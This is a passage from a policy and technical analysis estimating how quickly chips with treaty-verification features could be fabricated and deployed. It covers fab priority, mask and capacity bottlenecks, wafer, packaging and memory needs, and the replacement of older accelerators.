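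This changes how much checking the program should do before tape-out. Saving a week in the fab brings the first chips forward by seven days. If the second pass is also a week faster and $p$ is 58%, the average saving is about 11 days. A week of extra checking delays tape-out by seven days, so it has to cut $p$ by a little over four percentage points to make up for the delay, and by about 11 points to save more time than the week cut from the fab. Lowering $p$ from 58% to 45%, for instance, would save 21 days on average, or 14 after subtracting the week of checking.

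How much a week of checking achieves depends on what the team has left to check. Running the production firmware on an emulator for the first time would be well worth a week, but continuing tests that have stopped finding faults probably wouldn't be. The team should also keep checking after tape-out. A hand-carry lot that starts on day 14 doesn't reach layer 51 until about day 61, so even if a new mask takes two weeks, engineers have more than six weeks to correct the upper wiring without delaying the first chips.

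## From tape-out to first chips and to a useful fleet

An urgent program that already has a fab slot and its memory stacks could have working samples about five months after tape-out. It could have 100,000 accelerators about two months after that if it starts their wafers before it knows the design works. Replacing most of the world's older accelerators would take years, very little of it spent in the fab.

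### The combined schedule

The table adds up the stages, in days, for a single batch of samples. R marks a figure published by an analyst or someone in the industry. A marks an assumption, an estimate or a company's target. None of the figures are measured. The closest to a measured figure is Rapidus' 12.8-day lot, which probably wasn't a complete chip.

| Stage | Ordinary handling | Highest priority in an existing fab | Fab built for speed |
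|---|---|---|---|
| First masks | 14 (R) to 25 (A) | 9 (A) to 14 (R) | 9 (A) to 14 (R) |
| Wafers | 90 (R) to 140 (R) | 60 (R) to 90 (A) | 20 (A) to 50 (A) |
| Packaging and test | 42 (R) to 56 (R) | 21 (A) to 35 (A) | 21 (A) to 35 (A) |
| Bring-up | 35 (R) to 60 (A) | 35 (R) to 60 (A) | 35 (R) to 60 (A) |
| Total without a respin | 181 to 281 | 125 to 199 | 85 to 159 |
| Total with one respin | 371 to 546 | 259 to 382 | 179 to 302 |

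The 25 days for masks allow for remaking one early mask that fails. In the last column, the 50 days for wafers is Rapidus' target for ordinary lots. The 20 days are for a 15-day lot that has to wait for masks from a shop delivering four a day. The respin totals use the earlier assumptions of 30 days to correct the fault and two weeks for the second bring-up.

A program would have to be lucky at every stage to reach one of the low totals, and unlucky at every stage to reach one of the high ones. Values nearer the middle are better for planning:

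| Stage | Ordinary handling | Highest priority in an existing fab | Fab built for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First masks | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Wafers | 120 days | 75 days | 40 days |
| Packaging and test | 49 days | 28 days | 28 days |
| Bring-up | 35 days | 35 days | 35 days |
| Total without a respin | 218 days | 152 days | 117 days |
| Total with one respin | 445 days | 313 days | 243 days |

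With ordinary handling, wafer fabrication takes 120 of the 218 days. The highest priority saves 66 days, 45 in the fab and 21 in packaging and test, but fabrication still takes about half of the total.

In a fab built for speed, mask delivery limits the schedule. The 40 days assume that Rapidus meets its 15-day target and that masks arrive at two a day, so the lot spends 25 days waiting for masks. Doubling mask delivery to four a day would save 20 of those days, but cutting the fab's time to 10 days per lot would save none. With the faster mask delivery, the wafers would take less time than either packaging or bring-up.

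The fast fab would deliver samples only 35 days sooner than a hand-carry lot at an existing fab, and only if Rapidus meets targets it hasn't shown it can meet. A respin at the existing fab adds 161 days. Choosing a fab for its speed would therefore be a mistake if its process were even moderately more likely to cause a respin.

### Getting a production slot

These totals leave out any wait for a production slot, which can be longer than fabrication itself. Culpium reports that TSMC's customers normally tell the company how many wafers they will need each quarter. TSMC then plans its production and tells them what they will get, and their payment fixes the schedule. The deadline for this is now about six months before the wafers start. Fabrication and packaging take another four to six months, so a customer may have to commit a year before delivery.

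Suppose a program doesn't request capacity until the day of tape-out. Its early masks are ready on day 14, but its wafers can't start until about day 183, so the samples arrive around day 321 instead of day 152. That 169-day delay is almost four times the 45 days that a hand-carry lot saves in the fab.

Six months may also be optimistic for a newcomer, because TSMC may have no capacity left to sell. According to Culpium, analysts expected 3 nm capacity to be sold out well into 2027, and customers had taken most of the 2 nm capacity for the next two years.

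A program can avoid the wait by booking capacity while engineers are still designing the chip. The design may be late, as most chip designs are. But in a shortage, another customer would probably take the unused slot, so a delay needn't waste the capacity.

If it is too late to book a slot, the program needs another customer's. The swap is technically simple because blank wafers aren't tied to a design until the fab prints the first layer. TSMC could start the program's lot in place of another customer's next one, provided both use the same version of the 3 nm process. The program would then no longer have to wait for a slot, and the first masks would again limit how soon its lot could start.

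TSMC already moves capacity between customers. Chen reported in September 2026 that changes in large orders had led TSMC to adjust its allocations, and that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, was getting more 3 nm capacity. Nvidia and Apple still had the largest shares, so they are the most likely to lose wafers to a program of any size. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the US Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. However, people disagree about how far these powers reach in practice, and TSMC makes most of its 3 nm wafers in Taiwan.

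### How many wafers a fleet needs

If 70% of the 60 or so large dies on a wafer work, and each accelerator needs two, one wafer yields

$$\frac{60 \times 0.7}{2} = 21 \text{ accelerators}$$

A fleet of 100,000 accelerators therefore needs about 5,000 wafers, or 200 lots, and a million accelerators need about 50,000 wafers.

Yield is the least certain number here. Chip companies don't disclose it, and Epoch AI also has to estimate yields and dies per wafer, and warns that any errors carry through to its results. At 50% yield, a wafer would make 15 accelerators, and the million accelerators would need about 67,000 wafers.

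TSMC's 3 nm capacity is better documented. TechNode, a technology news site, put it at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026 and said this was still too little to meet demand. Zeng (2026), of the market research firm IDC, gave TSMC's target as 165,000. J.P. Morgan had expected at most 145,000 at the end of the year, well below both figures.

Capacity is still growing. According to 董's *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片*, TSMC's main 3 nm site should reach almost 180,000 wafers a month in the last quarter of 2026 and perhaps 200,000 to 210,000 in 2027. TSMC is expanding 2 nm even faster, though that doesn't help a program whose chip is laid out for 3 nm. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) appeared in August, and by late September 董 reported a year-end 2 nm target of 120,000 wafers a month.

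The next table compares the two fleets with one month of supply. It assumes a supply of 167,500 3 nm wafers and 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month, with 15 packages per CoWoS wafer. For memory, it uses DIGITIMES's forecast of 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, about 2.2 million a month, and assumes the program's chips use as much HBM as the average accelerator.

| | 100,000 accelerators | 1 million accelerators |
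|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Lots of 25 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Share of a month's 3 nm output | 3% | 30% |
| CoWoS wafers | 6,700 | 67,000 |
| Share of a month's CoWoS capacity | 5% | 51% |
| HBM stacks | 800,000 | 8 million |
| Share of a month's HBM for accelerators | 5% | 46% |

Packages that fail in assembly or final test would raise all of these numbers by about an eighth.

If the program gets 10% of each supply, it needs three months to get enough wafers for a million accelerators, about four and a half months to get the memory and just over five months to get the packaging. Packaging is narrowly the limit, but it takes almost eight months if the packages are larger and only ten fit on a wafer. Wafers become the limit only if the program gets a much smaller share of them than of packaging, for example 5% of the 3 nm output and 10% of the packaging.

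Estimates of packaging capacity agree fairly well. Zeng reported a target of 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month, and in June TrendForce relayed an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 for 2026. Outside packaging firms could add another 50,000 to 60,000, which would bring the industry close to 200,000. With 10% of that total, packaging a million accelerators would take less than three and a half months, and memory would become the limit.

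TrendForce also relayed a forecast that the gap between supply and demand for CoWoS would shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026 and ease further in 2027. Morgan Stanley's figures for 2027 imply a much larger gap, so planners shouldn't count on the shortage ending soon.

The main bottleneck has changed before. It was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, but logic wafers, packaging and memory have all been in short supply since 2023. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that shortages had spread to packaging equipment, materials and substrates. In October, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reported that Nvidia had made deals with six suppliers to expand substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical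 parts through 2028. Much of the new capacity that a program might use is therefore already reserved, which is another reason to work with Nvidia or another large buyer.

Memory supply is also hard to increase quickly. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, so a memory maker that switched ordinary lines to HBM would lose about three bits of ordinary memory for each bit of HBM it gained. The first stacks would still take around six months.

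### Whose chips a fleet would displace

In 2026, a government could have found most of the wafers for a large fleet by delaying phone and computer chips. TrendForce expected AI to take 36% of 3 nm capacity that year, which left more than 100,000 wafers a month for other products. The Decoder reported a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI's share would be about 86% by 2027. At 205,000 wafers a month, that would leave about 29,000 for other products, and a million accelerators would need all of those for more than a month and a half. The two estimates come from different analysts, so the actual change in AI's share may be somewhat smaller.

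A large program in 2027 would therefore mostly displace other AI chips. This would be bad for the companies that ordered them but good for a verification program, because displacing 100,000 ordinary accelerators would add 100,000 verifiable ones and keep 100,000 unverifiable ones from entering service.

### How soon a fleet could be ready

The fleet's date depends heavily on how much the program is willing to make before it knows the design works. The three main options are to start the fleet's wafers after bring-up, to start them with the samples but package them after bring-up, and to start and package them without waiting for bring-up.

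The table gives the number of days from tape-out until the last accelerator is ready. It assumes that the program gets 10% of each supply, that hot lots spend 90 days in the fab, and that packaging and test take 49 days. The packaging lines need 16 days to process an order of 100,000 accelerators and 156 days for a million.

| When the program starts the fleet | 100,000, no respin | 100,000, one respin | 1 million, no respin | 1 million, one respin |
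|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers after bring-up | day 307 | day 468 | day 447 | day 608 |
| Wafers at once, packaging after bring-up | day 217 | day 378 | day 357 | day 518 |
| Wafers and packaging at once | day 169 | day 351 | day 309 | day 491 |

The middle option seems best for 100,000 accelerators. It saves 90 days compared with waiting. If the design fails, the program may lose 5,000 wafers, which would cost about $100 million at $20,000 each, or perhaps twice that if they were run as hot lots. A rich program could afford that loss. The program can store the finished wafers in a die bank until bring-up ends.

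Packaging at once would save another 48 days, but it would put 800,000 memory stacks at risk, and during a shortage the program might not be able to replace them at any price. The risk could be worth taking if a treaty had a fixed date or the chip were only a small revision of a proven one.

For a million accelerators, the middle option risks about $1 billion of wafers to save the same 90 days. The program could reduce that risk by starting about half of the wafers early and the rest after bring-up. Packaging a million accelerators takes five months, so the early half would keep the packaging lines busy until the later wafers arrived. Starting only enough wafers for the first 100,000 would reduce the risk further, but the lines would package those in 16 days and then stand idle for about ten weeks.

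These dates all assume that governments will accept the chips as soon as bring-up ends. If outside testers need three more months to attack the samples, and the program waits for their results before packaging the fleet, the dates for the middle option slip by three months. If the testers found a security fault at that stage, it would have the same effect as a late respin.

### Why published estimates run to years

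Published estimates for verification hardware are much longer than any schedule above. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate two to five years to produce new chips with stronger security and fill the world's data centres with them. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate one to four years to change all the leading accelerator designs. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, repeats an older estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

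The table compares these with 120 days in the fab and with the full 218 days from tape-out to working samples under ordinary handling.

| Estimate | Total | Fab time's share | Tape-out to working samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 2–5 years | 7–16% | 12–30% |
| Petrie and Aarne | 3.7–7.9 years | 4–9% | 8–16% |
| Ansari | 5.5–8 years | 4–6% | 7–11% |

A hand-carry lot, which saves 45 days, would shorten these totals by 6% at most, and usually by 2% or 3%.

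The rest of the time before tape-out goes to deciding what the feature should do, designing it, fitting it into each company's chip and checking the result. A chip for a treaty is harder to develop because rival governments all have to trust it. Scher and Thiergart point out that there is little precedent for a high-performance processor that meets this standard.

Petrie and Aarne's low figure of one year leaves only about five months for design after 218 days of manufacturing and bring-up. It leaves no time for even one ordinary respin, which would take more than seven months. One year might be possible for a small change to a chip that engineers are already designing. Their upper figure of four years is closer to normal practice, since they cite reports that a major change to Nvidia's architecture takes about three years from design to rollout.

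Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes small security blocks that stop part of a chip from working unless it has recently received a valid licence. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of a chip like Nvidia's H100. Designers regularly add ready-made blocks of this kind. Adding them would barely change the number of wafers a fleet needs, but because the blocks contain transistors, the chip would need new masks from the bottom layers up. Engineers would also have to check that every important path through the chip passes through several blocks, which is a bigger job than designing one.

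### Replacing older chips

Replacing old chips is the largest part of the longer estimates. It accounts for 2.7 of the 3.7 years at the low end of Petrie and Aarne's range and about half of the total at the high end. The low end of Scher and Thiergart's range is two years, which is less than the replacement time alone, so it looks doubtful unless governments make owners retire their old chips early.

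The 2.7 to 3.9 years come from Epoch AI's data on how quickly newer Nvidia chips have outweighed older ones. Old chips mostly keep running, but the total computing power grows so fast that they become a small part of it. A simple model shows how this works. Suppose the world's AI computing power grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and a fraction $f$ of the new computing power has verification features. If nobody retires any chips, the share with features after $t$ years is

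$$f\,(1 - g^{-t})$$

The table uses a total that doubles every year, which is only an illustration.

| Years after the first verifiable chips ship | All new chips have features | Half do | A tenth do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% | 8% |
| 3 | 88% | 44% | 9% |
| 4 | 94% | 47% | 9% |

A program with 10% of production can't supply more than 10% of the total, however long it runs. Covering most frontier AI requires the features to become standard in nearly every accelerator that TSMC and its competitors make. That depends largely on law and commercial agreements, and moving lots ahead in the queue doesn't help.

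If computing power grew by only 50% a year, three years of fully verifiable production would cover 70% of the total instead of 88%. Petrie and Aarne make the same point about slower growth. Slower growth is a problem for a treaty that limits AI development, because if the treaty slows the construction of data centres, it also slows the replacement of older chips, unless it requires owners to switch those chips off or put them under inspection.

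Governments can reach agreements before existing AI chips are replaced. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with verification methods that are closer to ready and moving to secure chips later. They also suggest keeping the verification hardware separate from the AI chip, which avoids replacing millions of accelerators. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access to the data centres.

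Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers. Fab time is a small part of this as well. The extra processor doesn't need to be fast, so a fab could make it on an older process with fewer layers. Forty layers at 1.5 days each would take 60 days, or 5% to 16% of the total. The rest is design, testing, and building and fitting the enclosures.

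Making enough chips is also much less of a problem. About 1,300 chips of 50 square millimetres would fit on a wafer, so a million good ones would need roughly 900 wafers if 85% worked. The chips wouldn't need HBM, CoWoS or wafers from TSMC's crowded 3 nm lines. Installation could be slower than manufacturing. At one hour of work per accelerator, a million accelerators would take 500 people about a year. Rival governments might also want their own inspectors to watch.

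For existing data centres, a retrofit is therefore probably faster than new accelerators, even if it takes the full three years. New chips should be more secure in the long run, so it makes sense to work on both.

### What faster design changes

Most of the time before tape-out goes to engineering work, which AI is making faster. Wang's *Between Spark and Silicon* (November 2026) calculates what this could do to a chip project over the next three to five years. Wang chose the inputs for these hypothetical scenarios to show how the result depends on them, and says they aren't industry averages or forecasts.

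In the example of a custom chip developed up to a qualified die, writing the design takes 15% of the time, verification 35%, integration and physical checks 20%, manufacturing 20%, and testing the finished chip 10%. Each scenario speeds up the stages by different amounts and adds 3% for extra record-keeping and review. The shares in the last two rows follow from these inputs.

| | Starting point | Conservative | Central | Stretch |
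|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup in writing the design | – | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| Speedup in verification | – | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Speedup in manufacturing | – | None | 1.03 times | 1.1 times |
| Project length | 100% | 86% | 68% | 50% |
| Manufacturing's share | 20% | 23% | 29% | 36% |
| Manufacturing and chip testing | 30% | 34% | 41% | 50% |

In the stretch scenario, the project takes half as long, and manufacturing and chip testing take up half of that shorter schedule. Even if everything before tape-out took no time, the project would still take 30% as long as it did originally.

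The assumed speedups could easily be too low. *Design Conductor 2.0* reports that its agent, using models released in April 2026, could handle tasks 80 times as large as its predecessor could in December 2025, so a program that starts in a year or two should have much better tools than today's.

The next table applies the same reasoning to this section's schedules, which run 218 days after tape-out with ordinary handling and 152 days at the highest priority.

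| Time to design the chip | Total with ordinary handling | Share after tape-out | Total time that priority saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 25 months | 28% | 9% |
| 6 months | 13 months | 54% | 16% |
| 2 months | 9 months | 78% | 24% |

Priority saves 66 days in every row. That hardly matters in a two-year project, but it is almost a quarter of a nine-month one.

AI could also shorten the schedule after tape-out by finding faults before manufacturing. Lowering the chance of a respin from 58% to 30% would save as much time on average as a hand-carry lot, without delaying other customers.

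If design were very fast, the program would have to wait for fab capacity. Suppose the design takes two months and the program books its fab slot on the first day. The first masks are ready after two and a half months, but the wafers can't start until month six. That three-and-a-half-month wait is longer than the time saved by running the wafers at the highest priority. To avoid it, the program would have to reserve wafers, packaging and memory before design began, or have a government ready to give it another customer's place.
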